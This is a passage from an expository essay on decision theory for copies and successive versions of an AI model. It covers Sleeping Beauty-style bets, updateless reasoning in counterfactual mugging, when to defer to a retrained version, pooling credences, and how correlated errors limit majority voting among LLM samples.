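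His second calculation counts the effect of his new q at the second exit twice, once when he supposes that he is at the first exit and again when he supposes that he is at the second. We can remove the double counting by letting him change only what he does at the exit in front of him and assuming that he follows the original plan at the other. If he is at the first exit, continuing is then worth 2, because he will get 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in being at the first and second exits, the expected value of continuing is 1.6. Turning off is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected value is also 1.6, and he has no reason to depart from his plan.

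### A bet offered to one copy or two

Two copies in sealed rooms can also make the driver's mistake. Suppose the company tosses a fair coin and starts one copy if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. The copies are identical, and none can tell whether there is another. Each can use the company's money to buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most a copy should pay for the coupon?

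This is Armstrong's version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, restated for the company. Philosophers usually ask what credence a copy should have in tails. *Halfers* answer 1/2, because a copy already knew that somebody would wake up and so has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* answer 2/3, leaving 1/3 for heads, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. Armstrong thinks we can find the right price without settling this question.

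He considers what an agent would want its future copies to do if it could instruct them before the toss. If they all pay £x and the profits add up, heads costs x and tails earns 2(1 − x), so the expected profit is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2.

The copies should therefore pay up to £2/3. But if the agent cares about the average profit per copy, tails counts as only 1 − x. The expected value is then ½ − x, so the copies should pay no more than £1/2. Thirders would expect the first price and halfers the second, but both calculations give the coin an even chance, and the prices differ because the agents value two identical gains differently.

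Two coupons bring the company twice as much money as one, so their payoffs add. They would not add if the seller honoured only one coupon per customer and refunded the other. The company would then gain 1 − x on tails however many copies had bought one, and the right limit would be £1/2. The copies' shared utility function already determines which case applies, because it covers both outcomes in which one coupon pays and outcomes in which two do.

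When an agent averages over other people as well as its copies, the limit oddly depends on how many other people there are. It is £1/2 with only the copies, £4/7 (about 57p) with one other person, and about 65p with ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows. Armstrong compares this with a familiar problem for halfers, whose credences depend on which group of observers they regard themselves as randomly drawn from.

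If a copy does start from a credence, its decision theory also matters. CDT has it consider only its own purchase, while EDT has it treat its choice as a sign of what any twin will do. When payoffs add, the most it will pay is:

| Credence in tails | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| 2/3 | £0.67 | £0.80 |

Only two of the four combinations match the best plan. Armstrong observes that a halfer who follows EDT generally decides as a thirder who follows CDT does, so we can't infer either an agent's credence or its decision theory from its behaviour. A thirder who follows EDT counts the second copy twice, once in the credence and once in the payoff, as the driver does with the second exit. At a price of 75p, such copies would buy and lose 12.5p on average. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't count the second copy at all, and at 60p would turn down an average profit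 of 10p. Armstrong makes a related complaint that Briggs's betting argument for the thirder's answer depends on an assumption about how much the copies value one another.

### Copies that are no longer identical

Identical copies can safely assume that they will decide alike, but copies that have read different documents can't. Armstrong extends his theory to cover these copies with a *linking*, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical copies, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because copies that believed it would still do the same thing. Under *anthropic decision theory*, an agent accepts any self-confirming linking with other agents that would also accept it. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using ordinary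 probabilities such as ½ for the coin.

In his example, each of two agents may like the coupon's colour enough to value the coupon at 5p more. If the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it, they can still safely assume that they will decide alike. Between those prices, relying on that assumption can make it false, because an agent that likes the colour may then buy while the other declines.

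Armstrong claims only that following his theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory. He says it is incomplete for agents who differ, because they may have to negotiate over who should get most of the benefit from cooperating. Two copies that want the same outcomes don't have to negotiate over this, even if their evidence differs.

### Plans that no copy can improve alone

Game theorists treat many of these problems as cases of *imperfect recall*, in which an agent forgets something it once knew. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), count both the absent-minded driver and games played by teams as examples. The company's two copies, which read one signal each, are equivalent to a single agent that reads the first signal, acts on it, forgets it, and then reads the second. The same plans are available and have the same results. If the agent also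 can't tell whether it has been in its present situation before, it has a special kind of imperfect recall called *absentmindedness*, which corresponds to copies that can't tell which they are.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), compare three standards for a plan in such problems. All three use *information sets*, which are groups of situations that the agent can't tell apart.

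- The plan is best in advance if no other has a higher expected utility at the outset.
- It is stable under CDT, with a generalised version of the thirder's credences, if the agent never wants to change its present action while assuming that it follows the plan everywhere else, including in other situations in the same information set.
- It is stable under EDT, with credences that generalise one form of the halfer's view, if the agent never wants to change what it does throughout an information set while assuming that it follows the plan in all the others.

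A plan can pass a stability test and still be a poor one. Suppose two copies must each route payments to server A or server B without communicating. The result is worth 3 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and 0 if they pick different servers. The copies are identical and can't tell which one they are, and the plan is for both to pick B. A copy that follows CDT assumes the other will pick B, so it expects that switching would reduce the result from 1 to 0, and it stays with B. A copy that follows EDT expects the other to make the same choice it does, so it switches to A to raise the result from 1 to 3.

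If the copies are numbered, they are in different information sets, so in this model Copy 1 assumes under EDT too that Copy 2 will follow the plan. Picking B is then stable under both theories, even though the best plan in advance is to pick A, with or without numbers. Numbers helped the copies under the agreement rule, however, because one copy could vote for every shutdown while the other followed its signal. Numbering can do harm only if nobody compares whole plans before the copies start. Anyone who does compare them can always choose a plan in which both copies ignore their numbers.

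## How much say should a later version have?

An earlier version of an agent acts first, so it can often either fix a decision in advance or leave it to its successor. If the two versions share values, the successor's advantage is what it has learned in the meantime, which is usually reason enough to let it decide.

### Why the best plan usually leaves the decision open

Suppose the company's model must decide tomorrow whether to ship another change. As before, shipping is worth 10 if the change is sound and −30 if it is faulty, and holding is worth 0. Today's version has credence 0.2 in a fault. An overnight test will give a warning for 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones. Tomorrow's version will read the result and update by *conditionalisation*, so its new credence in a fault will be today's credence in a fault given that result. This will be 0.16/0.32 = 0.5 after a warning and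 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06, after a clean result.

Today's version could fix any of four plans:

| Plan | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| Ship only after a clean result | 5.2 |
| Ship whatever the result | 2 |
| Hold whatever the result | 0 |
| Ship only after a warning | −3.2 |

Tomorrow's version will follow the best of these plans without any instructions, because it will value shipping at −10 after a warning and at about 7.6 after a clean result. To see why, write the advance value of a plan π as

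EU(π) = Σ_e Pr(e) × EU(π(e) | e),

where the sum runs over the possible observations e, and π(e) is what the agent does after observing e if it follows the plan. Each term depends on only one of the plan's acts. We can therefore maximise the sum by maximising each term separately, and a version that has observed e does this when it chooses the best act by its updated credences.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the result for any number of successive decisions and credits it to Richard Bellman. A plan is best in advance if and only if the next act is best given the history so far, for every history that has some chance of occurring, assuming the agent chooses its later acts in the same way. We can check an act without knowing what the agent would have done after some other history.

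The result assumes that the agent remembers what it has observed and done, which the absent-minded driver does not, and that payoffs depend only on the agent's acts and the state of the world. When both assumptions hold, a later version that conditionalises should have full say. If today's version committed it to shipping, the better option on today's evidence, expected utility would fall from 5.2 to 2.

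### Today's credence as an average of tomorrow's

Today's version expects a warning with probability 0.32. Its expectation of tomorrow's credence in a fault is therefore 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × (0.04/0.68) = 0.2, the same as its credence now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this match as a general requirement, the *reflection principle*. In Pettigrew's version (*Choosing for Changing Selves*, 2018), your current credences should equal your current expectation of your future ones. If you think it equally likely that tomorrow you will be 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, you should be 65% confident now.

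Expected utilities behave the same way. Today's version values shipping at 2, the average of −10 and 7.6 weighted by the chances of a warning and a clean result. Pettigrew proves a version of this for agents who are also unsure what is objectively valuable. So if tomorrow's possible versions voted on a single act, each weighted by its probability, they would reproduce today's valuation. CDT's vote among future selves has the same form, but its weights are the agent's forecasts of its own choice rather than the probabilities of test results, which the agent doesn't choose.

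This agreement can break down if an agent has a range of credences. Suppose it rates each option by the lowest expected utility in the range, and can pay 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a fair coin lands heads. Its credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so it expects to gain 10 cents from the bet. Its credence that an unrelated delivery will arrive on time ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Tomorrow it will learn whether exactly one of "heads" and "on time" is true, and nothing else. Either answer will spread its credence in heads over the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the later version will rate the bet at −30 cents and refuse it. Today's version would accept the bet, even though it already knows that the later version will refuse it.

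According to *The Price of Relearning* (2026), committing to a plan and leaving each choice to a fresh later self agree for all bounded payoffs only if such an agent's beliefs satisfy two coherence conditions, neither of which implies the other.

### Pooling before or after learning

To replace two copies with a single successor, the company has to decide when to merge their credences. Suppose a payment provider is about to undergo a trial. E is the claim that the provider will pass, and H is the claim that a contract with it will save money.

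| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Credence in both E and H | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Credence in H given E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the company merges the copies now by linear pooling with equal weights, and the successor then learns E, the successor's credence in H will be 0.37/0.5 = 0.74. If both copies learn E first and the company then pools their credences in the same way, the successor's credence in H will be 0.5.

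The first figure is also a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Copy 1 considered E four times as likely as Copy 2 did, so it gets four times the weight once E turns out to be true. In general, a copy's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. Averaging the copies equally after the trial ignores Copy 1's better prediction.

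Keeping the weights equal can lead to a choice that both copies would have rejected in advance. Suppose the contract is worth 4 if H is true and −6 if it is false. If the provider passes the trial, Copy 1 will value signing at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, and Copy 2 will value it at −5. If the provider fails, a rival will offer a contract that Copy 2 will value at 3 and Copy 1 at −5. Suppose that before the trial the copies consider a plan to sign whichever contract is offered. Copy 1 values the plan at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4. Copy 2 is 80% sure that the provider will fail, so it also values the plan at 1.4. Both prefer the plan to signing nothing. But if the company averages their views equally after the trial, it will value either contract at −1 and sign neither, which violates even the weaker Pareto condition for plans. If it shifts the weights, it will value either contract at 1.4 and sign.

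### Weights that follow predictions

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves a more general result about two parties who share a machine and differ in both beliefs and utilities. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

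A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't do this. The colour doesn't change how much either of them enjoys cake, so the robot would have no reason to favour Alice after red and Bob after green. Critch and Russell show that every such policy leaves at least one of Alice and Bob expecting less than 27.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch showed that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with weights that shift as the machine makes observations. The machine estimates each party's expected utility using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies the party's original weight by the probability those beliefs assigned to the machine's observations. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto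 Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, describe this as settling a bet, because the machine prioritises the utility of whichever party predicts better. They also built a simple agent of this kind and observed this behaviour.

Giving more influence to whoever predicted correctly is a surprising rule for parties with different utilities, since being right about the colour of a cake doesn't make anyone more deserving of it. Copies with shared utilities avoid this problem because a shift in weight changes which predictions the group trusts but not its goals. The shift therefore amounts to conditionalising the pooled credence.

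It is still unclear whether the copies' agreement should be followed. Copy 1 likes the plan to sign because it expects the provider to pass, and Copy 2 likes it because it expects the provider to fail, so their unanimity is what Mongin calls spurious. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's views and still disagree. He notes that this is unrealistic if one has made observations that the other hasn't, because the second should then want to learn from the first. If copies with a common prior pool their evidence instead, the order makes no difference, because the total evidence is the same.

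Weights should shift in cases like the fake scouting reports, where each copy's weight is the company's credence that its set of reports is the genuine one. A successful prediction based on those reports is evidence that they are genuine, so the copy's weight should rise.

Critch also calls his model's clear line between the machine and its environment "highly inappropriate" for a machine that others may copy or simulate. Such a machine can face Newcomb-like problems in which its payoff depends on what it would have done after a different observation.

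### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), given here with the sides of the coin swapped. An honest and perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent first hears about the game when the predictor announces that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money.

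| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. But the version that has seen heads knows that paying will lose it $100 and gain it nothing. It has updated correctly and has the same utilities as before. Its credences also satisfy the reflection principle, since the earlier credence of 0.5 in heads is the average of 1 and 0. The conflict arises because what the agent receives after tails depends on what it would do after heads. The terms in the sum for EU(π) are no longer independent, so maximising each one separately doesn't maximise the total.

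*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game without a perfect predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then announces his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it and 25 cents by hiding it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. On average, showing low cards costs her 50 cents and hiding every card costs 25. To keep high cards secret, she must also hide low ones, even though she would rather show each low card once she has drawn it.

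An *updateless* decision theory has the agent choose the best policy from its earlier standpoint and then act on that policy. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), it is called updateless because the agent chooses its policy before updating on its observations. An *updateful* agent first updates and then chooses the act with the best expected consequences.

### The case for paying

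The main argument for paying is that the policy is worth $4,950 more by the agent's own utilities and earlier credences. An earlier version that knew about the game would be willing to give up almost that much to bind its successor. *Counterfactual Mugging* suggests a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay. An updateless agent gets the same benefit without the contract. It also gets the benefit in games nobody warned it about, as long as the predictor can work out what it would do.

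A commenter on Nesov's post asks us to imagine that the coin lands tails. The predictor tells you that she would have given you $10,000, but that she simulated your response to heads and you refused to pay. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so you should want to be someone who pays, which means paying when the coin lands heads.

A more ordinary case from the same discussion is a prize draw with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100 because you are out. It loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Many people would pay, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Another commenter replies that your continuing relationship with Bob gives you a reason to pay him that doesn't apply to the predictor. It's also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had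 expected you not to repay him.

Policies matter for threats too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a blackmailer who can predict an agent's response and threatens the agent if it would pay. Once threatened, the agent may do better by paying, but an agent whose policy is to refuse is less likely to be threatened.

### The case for refusing

An updateful agent can agree that a policy of paying would have been good, and that an earlier version should have bound it to that policy if it could. But the coin has landed heads, and nobody in the actual world gains anything if the agent pays. Both sides use the same utilities but disagree about whether an agent should still give weight to outcomes it knows didn't happen. If instead there were two copies, and one could pay $100 to earn the other $10,000, the company would really receive the money, and even an updateful copy would pay.

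The updateless answer also depends on which games the agent expected to play. In the discussion of Nesov's post, a commenter proposes a second predictor who gives $10,000 to agents who would have refused the first. If the agent has probability p of meeting the second predictor and otherwise meets the first, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent must use its earlier estimate of p even when it knows it has met the first predictor, which seems wrong to an updateful agent. Another commenter defends paying, arguing that a second predictor is much less likely to be watching too, given that someone has made the original offer.

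We also have to decide which earlier standpoint counts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that in Newcomb's problem the choice of standpoint can change the best advance policy under CDT. If the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a follower of CDT who plans after birth will still take both boxes. A similar difficulty arises for an AI model trained on data that already includes the result of the toss. None of its versions ever regarded tails as possible, so the updateless side must appeal to a standpoint that the model never occupied.

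*Embedded Agency* favours updateless reasoning in many cases but also points out that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Real agents have to think of new possibilities, so an earlier version doesn't know enough to make all its successors' decisions.

In practice, a later version would also have to find out whether the coin was ever tossed. The thought experiment stipulates that the predictor is honest, but anyone can make up a story about a coin toss. An updateless agent doesn't have to pay everyone who tells it one, since its policy can depend on the evidence that the offer is real. One commenter replaces the payment with killing fifteen people, and another answers that you would be more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. An earlier version has good reason to exclude requests like this from any policy of paying.

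### The version that might be a simulation

An updateful agent that follows CDT may have its own reason to pay. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, and only then, the predictor makes her forecast by running a simulated copy of the agent and telling it that the coin landed heads. An agent that hears "heads" can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy, and should consider the two equally likely. If it is real, paying loses $100. If it is the copy, paying causes the predictor to give the real agent $10,000. The expected gain from paying is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. This reasoning works only if the copy cares about the real agent's money, which it does if they share values.

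Cooper and colleagues study this approach in Newcomb's problem. If the agent gives a credence of 0.5 to being in the predictor's simulation, taking one box is worth $499,500 more under CDT than taking both. They extend the method to agents and predictors whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. Under certain conditions, CDT then always allows the best advance policy, though it may allow others too. The method requires the dependence to be continuous, so that a small change in policy doesn't cause a sudden jump in the prediction. They show that in some discontinuous cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can make CDT compatible with the best policy.

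A predictor might instead study the agent's code without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps still identify with the prediction if the prediction is certain to match what the agent does. An agent that rejects this suggestion is left with the original disagreement.

### When retraining makes a version unreliable

In the cases so far, later versions have updated correctly. When they won't, the reflection principle gives bad advice. In an example Pettigrew discusses, you have just taken psilocybin and know that in ten minutes you will be confident that you are floating in outer space. You shouldn't become confident of it now. His *Weak Reflection Principle* requires you to defer to your future credences only if you know that they will be rational and you will reach them from your current ones by a rational process.

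Retraining might not be such a process. If a company can predict that the next version will have lower credences in faults than the present one whatever the tests show, new evidence can't explain the shift. Either the present version's credences are too high or the retraining will distort the next version's. The company should find the cause before letting the new version decide.

Two versions may disagree even if both are rational. Pettigrew's character Franklin would now rather give part of his pension to health charities, but expects to prefer educational ones when he retires. He thinks both views are reasonable and that he will move between them rationally. Pettigrew observes that we don't usually think someone in this position should just adopt the later view, although the weak principle would require it. Similarly, retraining could replace one reasonable way of weighing evidence with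 another. The company would then have to look at the versions' records. If the new version's forecasts of faults have been more accurate, that is a reason to trust it, even if its predecessor couldn't have reached the same credences by conditionalising.

The acceptable risk of corruption depends on the alternatives. In the overnight test, retraining might, with probability c, make tomorrow's version read the results backwards. It would then ship only after a warning, and leaving the decision to it would be worth −3.2, compared with 5.2 if it read the results correctly. Leaving the decision to tomorrow's version is therefore worth 5.2 × (1 − c) − 3.2 × c = 5.2 − 8.4c. Shipping today is worth 2, so the company should wait for the later version unless c is above about 0.38.

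The company would do even better if a separate program applied the rule "ship only after a clean result", because it would then get the full 5.2 whatever happens to the model. This works because the test has only two results and the company knows what each one means. A later version can respond to an unexpected complaint from a bank, which a fixed rule can't do. The company could therefore set rules in advance for the decisions it can foresee and leave the rest to the later version, adding more checks the less it trusts the retraining.

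### One version at a time, or all of them together

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's earlier and later selves have any authority over the self that is now choosing. Brian Hedden defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what you should believe and do at a given time depends only on your state at that time. Your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. One motive for this view is that rational belief shouldn't depend on puzzles about personal identity, such as which of two people you become if you split in two. On this view, a model's saved plans and records are like testimony from another agent. The current version should use them as far as it has reason to trust them, whether they come from a predecessor or a parallel copy.

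Time-slice rationality doesn't by itself settle whether an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. It rules out paying just because an earlier version promised to. But an updateless agent doesn't need a promise, since it can compare the policies of paying and refusing when the predictor asks for the money.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) says that whichever self in the collective has to choose should use a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. This leaves open how much weight each self should get. If every version has the same utility function U, the weights don't matter, because any weighted average of U with itself is U.

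Only the part of his proposal about credences remains. He argues that an agent should decide using its current credences, which already incorporate what it knew before and what it expects to learn, and that it should ignore future credences it knows to be irrational. On both his theory and Hedden's, tomorrow's version in the overnight test should therefore use its own credences and the shared utilities.

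The time-slice view and Pettigrew's view disagree again if retraining changes the utilities. Suppose both versions value shipping a sound change at 10, but the new version values shipping a faulty one at −10, while its predecessor valued it at −30. The new version's credence in a fault is 0.4. Shipping is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 by its own utilities, so it should ship on the time-slice view. Pettigrew's view with equal weights values shipping a faulty change at the average, −20. Shipping is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the new version should hold the change back. The average makes sense only if the two versions' utilities are on the same scale. The company may reject both answers, since it wants the model to look after its customers and has no obligation to compromise with values that the model acquired by accident.

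## Do votes among copies of real AI models improve decisions?

A company can run one model several times on the same question and keep the most common answer. The usual argument for this is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under the theorem, the gains are large when voters make their mistakes independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

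### The jury theorem and shared errors

Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under the *Condorcet jury theorem*, as stated by Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, if p is above 0.5, the majority becomes more reliable as n grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. If p is below 0.5, that probability falls towards 0. The formula is

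P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k),

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. For five independent copies that are each right 70% of the time, this gives

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose that half the time all five copies give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.77. Extra copies help only when the votes are independent, so adding more can never raise this probability above 0.85.

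We can measure this dependence by ρ, the correlation between two voters' being right. It is 0 for independent voters, 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together, and 0.5 in the example. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For independent voters, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. So N correlated voters have the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. This is their *effective number*, and it never exceeds 1/ρ, however many voters there are. When ρ is 0.5, five copies have an effective number of 1.7, and a thousand have 2.0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar limit for AI models that judge other models' answers.

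### Weighted votes

When voters differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones should count for more. A vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of their option by p/(1 − p). If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule therefore gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and chooses the option with the larger total, assuming both options were equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

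In an example from Shapley and Grofman, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the better voters alone. If each vote is instead weighted by the base-10 logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, the better voters get a weight of 0.95 and the others 0.18. The two better voters then decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. With these weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

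Copies of one model with the same input are equally accurate, so a simple majority is the best weighted rule for them. Weights become useful when copies have read different material or belong to different versions, but the company has to know how accurate each copy is. Suppose two copies are right 90% of the time and a third 60% of the time. A simple majority is right about 92% of the time. If the company wrongly believes that the third copy is right 99% of the time, it will give that copy more weight than the other two combined. The third copy will then decide every vote, and the group will be right only 60% of the time.

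The weights also depend on how independent the voters are. Suppose one of three voters is always wrong and the other two are each right 90% of the time, but nobody knows which is which. A unanimous vote must be wrong, so the group should follow two-to-one majorities and reject unanimous ones. For voters who tend to vote alike, Shapley and Grofman suggest forming blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and weighting each bloc by its accuracy as if it were a single voter.

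### Repeated samples of one model

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, which samples several chains of reasoning from one model and keeps the most common final answer. In later experiments, the gain from voting depended heavily on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested groups of five copies on seven benchmarks. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 72.1% to 76.9%, and that of Llama 3.1-8B from 62.0% to 72.4%. For the Qwen model, just over half of the gain came from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 81% to 99%. On questions about professional medicine, it rose only from 78.7% to 79.4%. A likely reason is that the copies make different calculation errors but share the same gaps in medical knowledge.

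Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found much smaller gains in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. They sampled 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, up to 30 times per question, and asked for the answer before the explanation. Going from 2 samples to 30 improved the vote's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. The average correlation between samples was 0.78, so 30 samples carried about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Two of the models reason before answering even when the prompt asks for the answer first, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 samples. The other models changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points.

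For any given question, the samples are independent, so a large vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three-fifths of its yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 70%. A majority vote of five copies is right 72% of the time, but with more copies the figure falls towards 60%, because the majority becomes reliably wrong on the questions the model usually gets wrong.

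Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in tension. Repeated samples from a model illustrate this well. They are right more often than not when averaged over all questions, but their votes are independent only when the question is held fixed, and on a hard question each sample is more likely to be wrong than right.

Averaging numbers has the same weakness. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for order-of-magnitude estimates, bias shared by all of a model's samples accounted for about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%. Linear pooling among copies couldn't remove such a bias either.

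Extra samples are more useful when the answers can be checked. On school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, while at least one of 30 samples was right 54.4% of the time. A vote can't pick out a correct answer that only a minority of samples gave, but running tests sometimes can if the answers are code.

### Different models and later versions

Even different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

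Their data also include two models that resemble successive versions, since Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model builds on the language-only Llama 3.1 70B. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. If this is typical, a company that asks a new version to check its predecessor's work will catch few of the mistakes. One pair can't show that it is typical, although *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) also notes that models with the same architecture and fine-tuning data often converge on similar solutions.

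Voting among different models can do worse than using the best one alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent voters with the same error rates. Weighting the votes by measured accuracy gave 72.2%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, and the best model scored 90.5%. However, a company can identify the best model only if it already has correct answers to similar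 questions.

Kohli's title slightly understates how well a group with an effective number of two can do. In the example where copies share an answer half the time, a very large group also has an effective number of two, but it is right 85% of the time, about as often as five independent copies. The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies, and doesn't determine how often a majority is right.

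Mixing models worked better for numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the combined estimates of five small models from different developers had 26% less error than those of the average member, and less error than those of the best member. On mathematics and knowledge questions, however, voting among the same five models was 2.5 points less accurate than the best member alone.

### Discussion before the vote

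Copies can also debate, reading one another's answers and revising their own before they vote. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, debate usually did no better than an immediate vote. With the Qwen model, the best form of debate averaged 73.8% and voting averaged 76.9%. With the Llama model, the averages were 69.9% and 72.4%.

Their explanation treats each copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose a copy has a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.7. It then hears from another copy with the same belief and adds 1 to the count for that copy's answer. Its new probability of answering correctly is 8/11 if the other copy was right and 7/11 if it was wrong. The average is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7, so discussion doesn't improve the copy's expected accuracy.

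This model leaves out the reasons a copy gives for its answer, which might help other copies recognise when it is right. Choi and colleagues found some cases where debate did better than voting. When they told the copies to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists, the best form of debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine, compared with 82.4% for voting.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that revision nearly doubled accuracy on school mathematics, from 34.1% to 61.9% with five copies. But the gain was almost the same with one other copy as with 29. The copies had first answered without reasoning, so much of the improvement probably came from a chance to think again. The experiment didn't test this, because it had no copies that revised alone.

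### Copies with different evidence

In nearly all of these experiments, every voter had the same question and the same information, so samples of one model differed mainly by chance. The company's two copies have read different documents, which is closer to what the jury theorem assumes. Suppose each log has a 30% chance of containing information that leads every copy that reads it to the wrong choice. A majority vote among five copies that read the same log is right 70% of the time. If the copies read five separate logs, each misleading independently of the others, the vote is right 84% of the time.

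None of these experiments gives each copy facts that the others lack. The closest is in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which uses one model to classify the same speakers at city council meetings from three different representations of the input. The majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three methods alone, and between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it. This suggests that varying the input can lead a single model to make different errors.

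The results on debate are therefore weak evidence about whether the company's copies should talk to each other. Copy 2 can report that two past outages began in the same part of the code, which gives Copy 1 new information in addition to a vote. Copies that can share such facts can pool their evidence directly, as long as they count each document once.

### Can stated confidence serve as a credence?

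In a simple vote, a copy that is almost certain counts the same as one that is almost undecided. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the logarithmic weights to groups whose members report degrees of belief instead of votes. Copies could use this method if their stated confidence behaved like a degree of belief.

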